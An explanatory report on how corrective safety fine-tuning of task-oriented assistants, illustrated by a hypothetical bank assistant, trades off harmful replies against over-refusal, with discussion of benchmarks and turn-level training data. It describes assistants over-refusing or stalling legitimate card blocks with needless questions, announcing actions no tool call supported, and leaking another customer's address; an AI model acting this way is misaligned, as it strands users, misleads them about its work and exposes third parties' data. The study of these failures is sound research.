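# Trade-offs between safety fine-tuning and helpfulness in task-oriented dialogue systems

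## What is corrected in a task-oriented dialogue system, and what can the correction damage?

A task-oriented dialogue system converses with a user to complete a specific task, such as booking a table, changing a flight or blocking a bank card. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) lists customer service, travel planning, restaurant reservations and technical support among the usual settings. Unlike a general chatbot, such a system has a definite goal, and someone can check afterwards whether it was met, for example by looking in the bank's database to see whether the card is blocked.

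When a task-oriented dialogue system insults a caller or reveals something private, the developer can retrain its language model. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) use "safety finetuning" for all methods that adjust a language model in this way after its initial training. Corrective training is a type of safety finetuning that starts from flagged conversation paths, which are sequences of turns that a reviewer, a user or an automatic classifier has marked as leading to a harmful or forbidden reply. Because the retrained model also handles every other request, a change that fixes one reply can make another worse.

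### The parts of the system

*Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes how older systems split the work among four modules. The first interprets the user's words, the second tracks what the user wants, the third chooses the system's next action, and the fourth words the reply. Today a single language model can do all of this. A language model is a program that writes one word at a time, choosing each from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words given the text so far. It can still follow the older systems' steps. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) examines a design in which the model reads the dialogue history, writes down the user's constraints (Italian food, city centre), uses matching database records, chooses an action and then writes the reply.

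A language model can't block a bank card on its own. The operator, here the bank, gives it written instructions, usually called the policy, and tools, which are functions in the bank's software that the model calls by writing a name and some arguments. *FraudBench* (2026) simulates a bank whose agent has 17 tools, including ones for checking identity, freezing cards, changing PINs, transferring money and handing the caller to a human. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, provides a good example of a policy. Its bank agent must first find the caller's record through an email address, and it may freeze and unfreeze cards. Before it changes anything, it must list the details and get a clear "yes". It must not disclose or act on any other client's data.

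*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, which puts the policy, past messages and past tool results into one growing text. At each turn the model has to find the relevant facts in that text, decide whether it needs more, and produce a reply or a tool call. The conversation up to a given turn, including tool calls and their results, is called the trajectory.

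Correction is delicate in this design because the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce both refusals and tool calls. A developer can't simply retrain the part that words refusals and leave alone the part that blocks cards, though that was at least conceivable with four separate modules. The model also reads the whole conversation history with each new request, including any mistakes the assistant has already made.

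### An address and a lost card

In a hypothetical case, a caller to a bank's assistant passes the identity check and then asks for another customer's address. The assistant looks it up and gives it to her. Two turns later, she says she has lost her own debit card and asks the assistant to block it. A reviewer flags the steps that led to the disclosure, and the bank retrains its model. If the same caller makes the same requests again, the retrained model must refuse to give the address but must still block the card.

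Both answers are clear under the example policy from Singh and colleagues. The ban covers other clients' data but does not extend to a caller just because she once asked for it. The policy also lists freezing the caller's own card as something the agent may do.

Such a leak is plausible. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) put eleven voice agents through simulated calls to a bank's card desk. The agents passed all 33 calls in which the caller claimed a branch manager's authority to bypass verification, but only 11 of the 33 in which the caller probed for a name or address. The exact rate deserves little weight, because the researchers work for the company that sells the simulation platform, the callers were synthetic and a language model did the grading. Still, the results suggest that an agent can resist a direct attempt to bypass verification and yet leak personal details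 to a caller who asks less directly.

A caller who tries to get a stranger's address may look like a fraudster, but even a suspicious bank has little to gain by refusing to block the card. A block stops whoever holds the card from using it, and the bank can lift it later. A PIN change or a large transfer would give a fraudster more power, so the earlier question is a reason to pass those requests to a human.

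### Three kinds of failure

Reviewers flag conversations for quite different reasons, and the right correction depends on the reason.

Harmful content is text that does damage no matter who asks for it, such as abuse or instructions for a crime. In their position paper *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) point out that this harm depends on the output alone, so a developer can collect and label outputs and train the model to withhold the harmful ones. Refusal works here because withholding the text prevents the harm.

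Breaking an operator's rule is different because the same words can be allowed in one deployment and forbidden in another. *DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026), a study from Tencent's WeChat, describes prohibitions that are given in the instructions at run time and vary by request and by client company. A single model must follow a prohibition when it is present and answer the question normally when it is absent. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of violation: granting something the policy forbids and skipping a step it requires, such as identification or confirmation. If the policy requires confirmation, an assistant that blocks the right card without asking for it has broken a rule, even though it did what the caller wanted.

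An assistant can also take a harmful action on a legitimate request. For example, a caller asks it to block her lost card, and it blocks another card that she still needs. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives the wrong account for a transfer and the wrong recipient for an email as typical cases. The model needs to pick the right card, and training it to refuse more often would prevent the error only by denying the caller the service.

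The leaked address in the bank case is best classed as a broken rule, although Li and Zhao count leaked secrets as content harm. Reading the same address to the customer who lives there harms nobody, so the reply is wrong because of the relation between the data and the person who hears it. This matches Li and Zhao's account of harmful *actions*, in which the system exercises authority that nobody granted it. The classification matters in practice because a model that learns from the flagged conversation that addresses are dangerous will refuse to confirm the delivery address for the caller's own replacement card.

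Li and Zhao go further and conclude that training can't make actions safe at all, because the text the model reads doesn't show what the agent has been authorized to do. That may often be true for an agent working freely in someone's files. In the bank case, the text contains at least some of this information, because the policy states whose data the agent may disclose and the trajectory includes the result of the identity check. A model can in principle learn to use both. Whether corrective training teaches it to do so, or only to become more cautious when the word "address" appears, is an empirical question.

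### What the training methods do

Four methods account for most of what follows, and the flagged address is enough to explain them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce chosen example replies. Someone writes a good answer to the address request, perhaps "I can't share another customer's details, but I can help with your own account", and training makes those words more likely after that trajectory. The bad reply isn't used, which Li, Li and Que count as a weakness because the model is never trained on examples of replies marked as wrong.

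Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the bad reply as well. The developer supplies two replies for the same trajectory and marks the polite refusal as preferred and the reply that leaks the address as rejected. Training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Because the label applies to each reply as a whole, training penalizes harmless words in the leaking reply ("Of course, let me look that up") along with the street and house number.

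In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own replies rather than learning from prewritten ones. A person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result therefore depends heavily on how replies are scored. If the score rewards keeping the address secret but gives no credit for the card request, a model that refuses both requests scores as well as one that handles both correctly.

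Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the word probabilities of another, the teacher. In the version that Li, Li and Que build on, the student writes the reply and the teacher provides its own probabilities at every word, which gives much finer guidance than one score at the end. The teacher can be a model no larger or more capable than the student, but with the rule and a reminder to comply in its prompt.

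Each of these methods acts on the replies in the training data. If those replies all come from the flagged path, the card request is not among them, and how the corrected model handles it is a side effect of what it learned about the address. The result may still be what the developer wants.

### Four kinds of damage

The most obvious damage is over-refusal, which means refusing or evading a request that the system should have fulfilled. Here, the corrected model refuses the card request. The two requests share a caller, a trajectory and a lot of vocabulary (account, customer, details), and a model that has learned to refuse based on any of these will refuse both.

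Needless questions are harder to spot. The corrected assistant asks the caller to confirm her email a second time, then to give a card number it could look up, then to say why she wants the block. It only needs to ask her to confirm the block, because the specimen policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change. Singh and colleagues observe that a trajectory can be full of unnecessary questions and still earn full credit, because the usual measure is based only on whether the task succeeded in the end. Task completion, meaning that the user's legitimate task was done correctly and within the operator's rules, therefore doesn't reflect this damage unless the caller hangs up before the task is done.

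A vague answer can be worse than a refusal, because a caller who is refused at least knows to try another route. Suppose the assistant replies that it takes card security very seriously and that lost cards should always be blocked promptly. It has neither refused to help nor blocked the card, and the caller may well believe that her card is safe. Related failures occur even without corrective training. Meyer and colleagues compared what their voice agents told callers with the record of tool calls and found at least 27 explicit mismatches, including announcements of changes that no tool call supported.

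Finally, the model may become worse at the task itself, accepting a request but then calling the wrong tool or freezing the wrong card. Li and Zhao cite earlier work on models trained to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. The trained models failed at the first step of 47 to 77 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 per cent for the untrained model. Because that training had a different target from training on a bank's flagged conversations, the figures should not be applied to the bank's system. They do show that safety training can damage performance on ordinary tasks that contain no threat.

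The right fix depends on what the retraining damaged. A developer who sees only that fewer cards get blocked after retraining can't tell whether the model refuses more requests or has become worse at carrying them out. In the second case, more examples of compliance won't teach the model to tell the cards apart.

### Why safe and helpful need separate scores

Helpfulness is how far a reply, or a whole conversation, meets the user's legitimate need. Anwar and colleagues note that making an assistant more harmless may make it less helpful, but they describe the evidence on how deep such trade-offs go as mixed. The bank case shows why helpfulness and safety should be measured separately. Before correction, the assistant leaks the address and blocks the card. A badly corrected assistant protects the address but leaves the card active. If each properly handled request earns one point, both assistants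 score one out of two, even though they fail on different requests.

The same kind of gap appears in real test results. Kang and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT 5.4 through simulated airline tasks, some of which call for a refusal and some for an action. Without any added safeguard, the agent succeeded on 86.5 per cent of the refusal tasks and 43.3 per cent of the action tasks, a difference that is not visible in the pooled success rate of 64 per cent.

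A safety score alone is no better. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compute safety from how often an agent violates constraints and how severe the violations are. They keep this score separate from their overall average so that the average doesn't hide rare disasters. This suits their purpose, but an agent that declines every request violates nothing and so gets a perfect safety score. Li and Zhao would report separately whether the agent did the task, whether it stayed within its authority, and whether it resisted hostile instructions. An agent that refuses everything fails the first test, and they add that refusing isn't safe anyway, because it "strands the user".

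Researchers disagree about whether an agent's failure to act should count as unsafe. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, gives a blanket refusal no safety credit when there is a clear safe way to finish the task, but it classifies the run as incapable rather than harmful. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) includes "procedural deviation or inaction" among the ways an agent can be unsafe. The classification should depend on what the user loses by waiting. Someone whose restaurant booking fails can phone the restaurant. As Rabanser and colleagues stress, a customer-service chatbot, unlike a coding assistant, has no human reviewing its output before it takes effect.

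Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a US customer who tells the bank about a lost debit card within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50 of unauthorized transfers, while one who tells it later can be liable for up to $500. According to the official interpretation from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the extent of liability depends solely on how promptly the customer reports the loss. The caller in the example could argue that telling the assistant counted as reporting it, but she would be arguing this with her bank after the money was gone. Her card would have stayed active in the meantime because the model had learned to be careful with addresses.

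## How is over-refusal measured when there is a task to finish?

Once the bank has retrained its assistant, it has to measure two error rates. The harmful-reply rate is the share of requests the assistant should refuse that get a harmful or forbidden reply. The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant refuses or evades. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write these as the conditional probabilities P(unsafe output | toxic prompt) and P(refusal | benign prompt). A developer can bring either rate to zero by ignoring the other, so a test has to report both.

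### From rates to callers

When most requests are legitimate, a small rise in the over-refusal rate can block far more requests than the number of harmful replies prevented. For example, an assistant might handle 100,000 conversations with one request each, of which 500 call for a refusal. Before correction, it gives a harmful reply to 20 per cent of those 500 and refuses 1 per cent of the other 99,500. Correction cuts the harmful-reply rate to 4 per cent and raises the over-refusal rate to 3 per cent. Harmful replies fall from 100 to 20, while blocked legitimate requests rise from 995 to 2,985. Correction therefore prevents 80 harmful replies and blocks 1,990 more legitimate requests, about 25 for each harmful reply prevented.

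The bank might accept that trade-off if the 80 were home addresses handed to strangers and the 1,990 were questions about opening hours, but it probably shouldn't if many of the 1,990 callers had lost a card.

The ratio is so high because requests that call for a refusal are rare. If p is their share of all requests, the number of legitimate requests blocked per harmful reply prevented is

(1 − p)/p × (rise in over-refusal rate)/(fall in harmful-reply rate).

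In this example, the model blocks about 25 legitimate requests (199 × 0.02/0.16) for each harmful reply it avoids. If one request in twenty called for a refusal, it would block only 2.4 with the same error rates. Whether a correction is worth making can therefore depend on how often a deployment receives requests that call for a refusal.

Merging the two rates into one score makes the result depend on the mix of requests in the test. This assistant's share of correct replies rises from 89.5 to 96.5 per cent on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of request, but falls from 98.9 to 97.0 per cent on the bank's own traffic. Counting violations over all conversations is no better. The compliance measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, the share of tasks without a violation, would rise from 99.90 to 99.98 per cent, which hardly looks like an improvement.

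### Prompts that only look dangerous

Most published over-refusal rates come from lists of single prompts that resemble harmful requests but are harmless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a word with a second meaning ("kill a Python process", that is, stop a program), and others ask for a definition or set a violent act in a video game. It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as a question about killing a person, to identify models that comply with everything.

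Two of the ten kinds concern privacy and are closest to the bank's problem. Their safe prompts are requests for things like the address of the White House or a fictional character's password. GPT-4 answered nearly all the other prompts but fully refused 52 per cent of those about fictional characters. An early Llama 2 model refused to say where the British prime minister's office was. Röttger and colleagues suspect that it responded to the type of information requested without taking enough account of whom the information was about. A bank assistant makes the same mistake if it refuses to confirm a caller's own delivery address.

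Writing prompts by hand is slow, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated it for *OR-Bench*. They had a lightly restricted model write 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one into five harmless requests that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 safe prompts, plus 600 toxic ones as a check. A hard subset contains about 1,000 of the safe prompts, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models, so refusal rates on it are high by construction. Claude 3 Opus refused 91 per cent of the subset, and Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use.

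An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, built PHTest by searching for such prompts directly. Starting from a model whose weights they could inspect, they built each prompt q word by word to maximize

log π(q | context) + β log π(refusal | q),

where π is the model's own probability. The first term favours prompts that read naturally, and the second favours prompts that make the model likely to open with a refusal. They kept the weight β moderate, because prompts that make a refusal very likely tend to be genuinely harmful. People then labelled the surviving 3,260 prompts, 2,069 as harmless and 1,191 as controversial.

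The controversial label helps an operator distinguish refusals of harmless prompts, which are faults, from refusals that may be deliberate. Between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet, refusals fell from 70 to 34 per cent on the harmless prompts but only from 87 to 62 per cent on the controversial ones. A bank would need to label its own borderline cases in the same way, such as a customer asking how thieves copy cards.

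None of these lists can supply the 1 and 3 per cent figures in the worked example. Their prompts are deliberately close to the line between safe and unsafe, and few callers to a bank will ask anything like them. An and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that ordinary conversations rarely trigger false refusals, so a test made of them would miss the problem. The lists are therefore suitable for comparing models, but the bank has to use its own traffic to estimate how many callers a correction will block.

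### Do models that refuse more do less harm?

Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. On that evidence, most models achieve safety by over-refusing. Al Hasan and Biswas got a very different result in their 2026 audit of 21 models with downloadable weights. They ran the models on OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen (hate speech) and BOLD (mostly harmless), and collected more than 7.1 million replies. Two judge models classified each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. On OR-Bench, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, which is effectively zero.

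| Model | Benign prompts refused | Toxic prompts given an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

The table supports part of the audit's conclusion. Qwen-2.5-7B does well on both counts and Airavata does badly on both, so a refusal rate alone can't show whether a model is safe. The near-zero correlation is weaker support because it depends heavily on Airavata. Without that model, the audit's published rates give a coefficient of about −0.4, which suggests a modest trade-off among the remaining twenty. The studies also define safety differently. Cui and colleagues count only refusals of toxic prompts as safe, while the audit also counts harmless answers to them.

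The bank is changing one model, so a comparison of 21 models built by different companies is weak evidence of what happens when a developer makes a single model more cautious. Cui and colleagues ran a closer test by adding an instruction to be both helpful and safe to the prompts of four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate then rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and about 55 on safe ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10. Although the experiment tested an instruction rather than training, all four models became both safer and more prone to over-refusal, and the amount of over-refusal that came with each gain in safety varied widely.

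The audit covers only older open models. In August 2026, Jordan tested six current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The classic over-refusal lists were nearly saturated, meaning that current models answer almost everything on them.

Some models still over-refuse. On the benign prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of biology research questions, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7 per cent, though there were only twelve benign prompts, each tried five times. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of 1,490 requests about laboratory protocols. Refusal rates also vary with framing. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6 per cent of all the *RefusalBench*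 prompts in their basic form and 86.7 per cent under one alternative framing. An over-refusal rate measured on one subject in one wording is therefore weak evidence of the rate on a different subject, such as banking.

Some refusals come from the provider's blocks rather than the model's weights. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate text environments, recorded 3,696 provider refusals, all from four Claude models, which refused between 41 and 80 per cent of their items. The stated reason for 99.4 per cent of these refusals was a restriction on cyber content. Jordan logs these provider blocks separately from the model's own refusals. A bank that builds on another company's model should do the same, or it may blame its corrective training for refusals that more training can't remove.

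### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The simplest way to score refusals is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Röttger and colleagues compared this method with hand labels. When GPT-4 was asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, it began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster, and the phrase matcher wrongly counted the reply as a refusal. The same error could occur with a bank's assistant, which should often begin by saying it is sorry when a caller has lost a card.

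For Llama 2 with its original instructions, human raters classified 38 per cent of the replies to safe prompts as full refusals and another 21.6 per cent as partial refusals. Phrase matching gave a total of 48.4 per cent, while GPT-4 classified 30.4 per cent as full refusals and 5.6 per cent as partial. The over-refusal rate for the same replies therefore ranges from about 30 to 60 per cent, depending on the scoring method and whether partial refusals count. The ranking of the models was the same under every method. Cui and colleagues found much smaller gaps between phrase matching and GPT-4, 2.4 per cent for one model and 1.2 per cent for another. Phrase matching may therefore be good enough to rank models, but it may be too imprecise for a before-and-after comparison of one model, which has to detect a change of perhaps two points.

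Partial refusals are especially hard to score in banking dialogues. *XSTest* applies the label to replies that both refuse and answer, such as one that calls it unsafe to kill time at an airport and then suggests ways to pass it. "I can't discuss other customers, but I have blocked your card" also does both, but it is the right reply to a caller who asked about another customer and wanted a card blocked. *XSTest* counts a reply that offers only an alternative as a full refusal, even though an alternative may be the best help the rules allow. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, calling refusal "a false binary".

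*XSTest* is more lenient about what counts as compliance. It classes any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. This is reasonable for a test that measures only refusal, but an assistant asked to block a card would pass even if it blocked the wrong one.

Judge models agree far more closely on over-refusal than on harmful compliance. In the audit, the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, while their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11 per cent under one judge and 1.12 per cent under the other. The disagreements cluster on replies that begin with a disclaimer or help indirectly. A developer who used one judge before correction and another after it could record a large safety gain even if the model had become no safer.

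Even careful scoring rules designed for chat can give wrong results on tasks. Jordan counts a reply as compliance only if two judges both label it that way, and clarifying questions don't count. The example bank policy requires the assistant to ask for a "yes" before it freezes a card, so a scorer that stops after one reply would mark a correct first step as a failure.

### Earlier turns and tools

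Isolated prompts also lack a conversation history, and even a harmless history can change the result. Jordan asked nine models for a critical verdict on real institutions, sometimes directly and sometimes after an innocent factual question on the same topic. Asking the factual question first lowered compliance on all nine, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3 per cent of the requests when asked directly and 10.8 per cent when the factual question came first. Opus 5 had already refused each of the 60 requests at least once, and none resembles a banking task, so the size of the drop won't carry over. But a bank's callers seldom open with the card request, so testing it only as a first message doesn't reflect how they usually make it.

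Adding tools, by contrast, lowers refusal of harmful requests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful requests, first in conversation and then as tasks to carry out with tools. With tools, refusal rates fell by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B's dropped from 94 per cent to 10 per cent. All eight models also refused less when they were shown the tools but told to answer in words. The researchers used a judge model to score the plain conversations but searched for tool calls once tools were present, so the change in scoring may account for part of the gap. Still, a harmful-reply rate from a chat test could badly understate how often an assistant with 17 banking tools will carry out harmful requests.

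### Checking the database

A task-oriented test can avoid much of the argument over wording by looking at what the agent did. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The agent gets a policy, a database and tools, while a second language model plays the customer from a written scenario. In the telecoms tasks the customer also has tools, such as one for switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone, and the agent must talk the customer through using them.

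*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes two checks that determine whether an agent passes an airline or retail task. One inspects the database after the conversation, and the other confirms that the agent told the customer everything essential. Telecoms tasks instead use tests of the final state, such as whether the customer's service is connected.

The airline results of Kang and colleagues come from this test. They count 24 airline tasks that require a refusal and 26 that require a permitted change, compared with 7 and 107 for retail and 43 and 71 for telecoms. When they added ToolGuard, a safeguard that checks proposed tool calls with fixed code, to their GPT 5.4 agent, its success on the airline tasks rose from 86.5 to 96.9 per cent where a refusal was required but fell from 43.3 to 21.2 per cent where a change was required. Their own safeguard, which guides the agent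 through the policy step by step, raised the original agent's success to 97.9 per cent on refusals and 58.7 per cent on changes. Neither method retrains the model, but scoring the two kinds of task separately would also show whether corrective training had made an agent worse at permitted actions.

A success rate based on the final state of the database doesn't show how a conversation failed, because a refusal, endless questions and a promise the system doesn't keep all leave the database unchanged. Subtracting the success rate from 100% therefore doesn't give an over-refusal rate, and someone still has to read the failed conversations to count the refusals.

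The database check also can't detect leaks of customer data, which the bank most needs to catch. An agent could read out another customer's address without changing any record. The check on communicated information would miss the leak too, because it looks for things the agent should have said. *τ²-Bench* does allow written assertions about the conversation itself, and the bank would need one stating that the address never appeared.

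The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found customer errors in 40 per cent of retail conversations from the earlier version of the test, and errors they classed as critical in 12 per cent. For the new telecoms tasks, the figures were 16 and 6 per cent. Retail has only seven refusal tasks, so the result of one task changes the score by 14 percentage points. Running each task once is not enough either. Kang and colleagues' unguarded agent succeeded in all four attempts on only 19.2 per cent of the airline's change tasks, less than half its average success rate on them.

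Many of the policy's rules also come up in only a few tasks. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, note that the original test contained flawed and ambiguous tasks, some of which its successor τ³-bench repairs. They used two judge models to identify which airline rules an agent could break in each of the 50 repaired tasks. The share of rules that came up in at least three tasks was 31 per cent by one judge's labels and 46 per cent by the other's. An agent could become too strict or too lax in applying half the policy, and its score might barely change.

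### One score or three?

Li and Zhao object to scoring refusal and compliance at all. The usual score gives an agent one point for refusing a malicious request or complying with a benign one, and nothing otherwise. They prefer three separate tests: competence (did the action achieve what the user wants?), restraint (did it stay within the agent's authority?) and resistance (did it avoid serving a malicious request or an injected instruction?). They call an action aligned only if it passes all three.

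They object to using a single yes-or-no measure, whether the agent refuses, to score both competence and resistance. An agent that refuses more appears more resistant but does less of its work, so safety and usefulness seem to conflict. They conclude that this apparent trade-off is an artefact of the score. The bank's two requests test that conclusion.

| What the assistant does | Refuse–comply score | Competence | Restraint | Resistance |
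|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the lost card | 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| Refuses to block it | 0 | fail | pass | pass |
| Blocks a different card | 1 | fail | fail | pass |
| Praises prompt blocking, does nothing | 1 | fail | pass | pass |
| Reads out the stranger's address | 0 | pass | fail | fail, if the caller means harm |
| Refuses to give the address | 1 | fail | pass | pass |

The third and fourth rows support their criticism. In both, the assistant refuses nothing and so gets a perfect score on the usual measure, but the caller's lost card is still active. Restraint measures another kind of failure that the usual score misses. If the assistant froze the caller's whole account when she asked only about one card, it would have complied with a benign request but also stopped her rent payment.

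Li and Zhao's definition doesn't work for the last row. The caller wants the address, so a correct refusal fails the competence test and counts as not aligned. No reply to that request could pass all three tests. The definition can be fixed by judging competence only on what the user may legitimately have, as task completion already does here. The assistant then passes if it withholds the address and blocks the card.

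The claim that the trade-off is an artefact of the refuse–comply score is less convincing. An assistant that handles both requests correctly gets full marks on both, so the score doesn't create the trade-off. It appears when a model can't tell the two requests apart, and a better score wouldn't remove it. In the worked example, three separate tests would record the 1,990 newly blocked requests as failures of competence, but those callers still wouldn't have received help.

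## How does a flagged conversation become training data?

A model can learn to treat the address request and the card request differently only if its training examples pair them with different replies. The developer has to turn a flagged conversation into such examples, each of which pairs a situation with the reply the model should give.

Suppose the bank's flagged conversation has five turns. The caller passes the identity check, asks for another customer's address and gets it, asks for her own balance, and then reports her lost card. The assistant asks her to confirm the block, she answers "yes", and it blocks the card. Four of the assistant's five responses were right.

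### Finding the turn that went wrong

The leak is easy to find because the address appears in the assistant's reply, but the assistant first went wrong when it looked up the other customer's record. The example policy forbids acting on another client's data as well as disclosing it, so the developer should correct both the lookup and the reply. A model trained only on the corrected reply might keep fetching the record and then decline to disclose its contents.

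Other errors become apparent only long after the assistant makes them. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a traveller who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records this as a departure before 6 p.m. Every flight it then offers is wrong, but the traveller's rejection doesn't show which earlier misunderstanding caused the problem. Similarly, an assistant that blocks the wrong card may have misunderstood the caller several turns earlier, when she said which card she had lost.

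Their method, Loci, considers every request x that the user might have had in mind and estimates its probability b(x) from the conversation and the rejection. It then scores the interpretation that the assistant recorded at each turn i:

c_i = the sum of b(x) over every request x that the interpretation rules out.

If evening flights hold 80 per cent of the probability, the recorded "before 6 p.m." scores 0.8 and becomes a strong suspect.

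Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on MultiWOZ, a collection of task-oriented dialogues, after inserting errors such as changing a hotel's area from east to west. Loci's first choice was an actual error in 75.8 per cent of cases, compared with 65.5 per cent for the best alternative. Always choosing the latest turn was right in 51.3 per cent of cases, no better than choosing at random (52.8 per cent). A reviewer who marks the turn where a failure becomes visible may therefore often mark the wrong one. Errors are probably harder to find in real logs than in this test, which used artificial errors and a closed list of possible requests. Loci repairs conversations in progress and doesn't produce training data, but a developer who wants training data also has to locate the error.

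A person or a separate model should locate the misunderstanding, because the assistant's own model is poorly suited to the task. When Morosini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B look for its own misunderstandings in a guessing game, recovery took far longer than with Loci, which cut the number of extra interactions by 41.1 per cent. They suggest that whatever led the model to misread the conversation also affects its diagnosis.

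### One example per turn

The developer next cuts the conversation into one trajectory per turn. If u stands for a user's message and a for the assistant's response, the trajectory at turn t is

τ_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, …, u_t),

which is everything the model has in front of it when it must produce a_t. Five turns give five trajectories, and each gets its own label and its own reply.

| Trajectory ends with | Label | Response in the training data |
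|---|---|---|
| Caller gives her email address | Keep | Original identity check |
| Caller asks for another customer's address | Correct | No lookup; declines and offers help with her own account |
| Caller asks for her own balance | Keep | Original answer |
| Caller reports her lost card | Keep | Original request to confirm the block |
| Caller says "yes" | Keep | Original tool call that blocks the card |

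A tool-using assistant may take several actions in one turn, such as looking up a record and then replying. In that case, the developer can cut the conversation again before each action.

The last three trajectories still contain the leaked address, because each includes the assistant's original answer at the second turn. But if the correction works, the model will usually have refused to give the address before it receives the card request. The developer should therefore add a second copy of these trajectories, with the corrected answer in place of the leak. The original copies remain useful because the model may still sometimes leak an address, and a caller who receives one by mistake still needs her card blocked.

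### Why one label for the whole conversation is too coarse

It would be quicker to label the entire conversation as bad, but this would also penalize the card block. The log-probability of the assistant's responses is a sum with one term per turn:

log π(a_1 | τ_1) + log π(a_2 | τ_2) + … + log π(a_5 | τ_5).

Training that lowers this sum can lower any of its terms, including the last, which corresponds to the tool call that blocks the card. The effect is more direct with supervised fine-tuning. If the developer replaces every response in the flagged conversation with a refusal, the data will include an example of refusing to block a lost card.

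Pairing the bad conversation with a good one, as direct preference optimization does, only partly solves the problem. Both conversations may end with the assistant blocking the card, after a refusal in the good one and after a leak in the bad one. The model then learns that blocking the card is right after a refusal but wrong after a leak, although the caller's need is the same.

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) train agents on simulated social dialogues such as negotiations. They point out that methods that compare whole conversations treat the faultless turns of a bad conversation as bad outputs, which adds noise to the training. To avoid this, they have GPT-4o identify the faulty turn, and they rerun the conversation five times from just before it. If the best of these new versions scores higher than the original, GPT-4o selects the stretch that made the difference. Training compares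 only that stretch with an equally long stretch of the original.

Agents trained with this method scored 8.56 out of 10 for achieving their goals when talking to copies of themselves, against 8.29 and 8.28 for agents trained with two methods that compare whole conversations. The gains are small and come from a single test run. Agents trained on one turn alone scored only 7.95, so the narrowest label isn't always the best. Success in a negotiation depends on several turns, but a leaked address does its harm in one reply, so it makes sense to correct only that turn. For a wrongly blocked card, it would be better to correct every turn from the misunderstanding to the tool call.

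A model can learn the wrong lesson from correctly labelled turns. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models trained to refuse harmful requests also come to associate refusal with harmless cues in those requests. The choice of training replies can make this less likely.

### Writing the corrected reply

The simplest correction is a standard apology, but a reply written to follow an explicit rule can give the caller more information. For *Dialguide* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2022), annotators wrote guidelines for chat models in the form "if x, then y", and replies that followed them. A bank's guideline might be "if a caller asks for another customer's details, then decline and offer help with the caller's own account".

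Annotators also edited replies that followed a guideline, changing as little as possible to make them break it. Gupta and colleagues used these near misses to train a model that checks whether a reply follows a guideline. Its accuracy rose from 86.2 to 89.2 per cent on a test containing near misses and hardly changed on the ordinary test.

The bank could build similar pairs for its assistant. In the good reply, the assistant confirms that the caller's replacement card will go to the address on her record. The bad reply has the same wording but gives someone else's address. A model can tell the two apart only by comparing the address with the caller's record.

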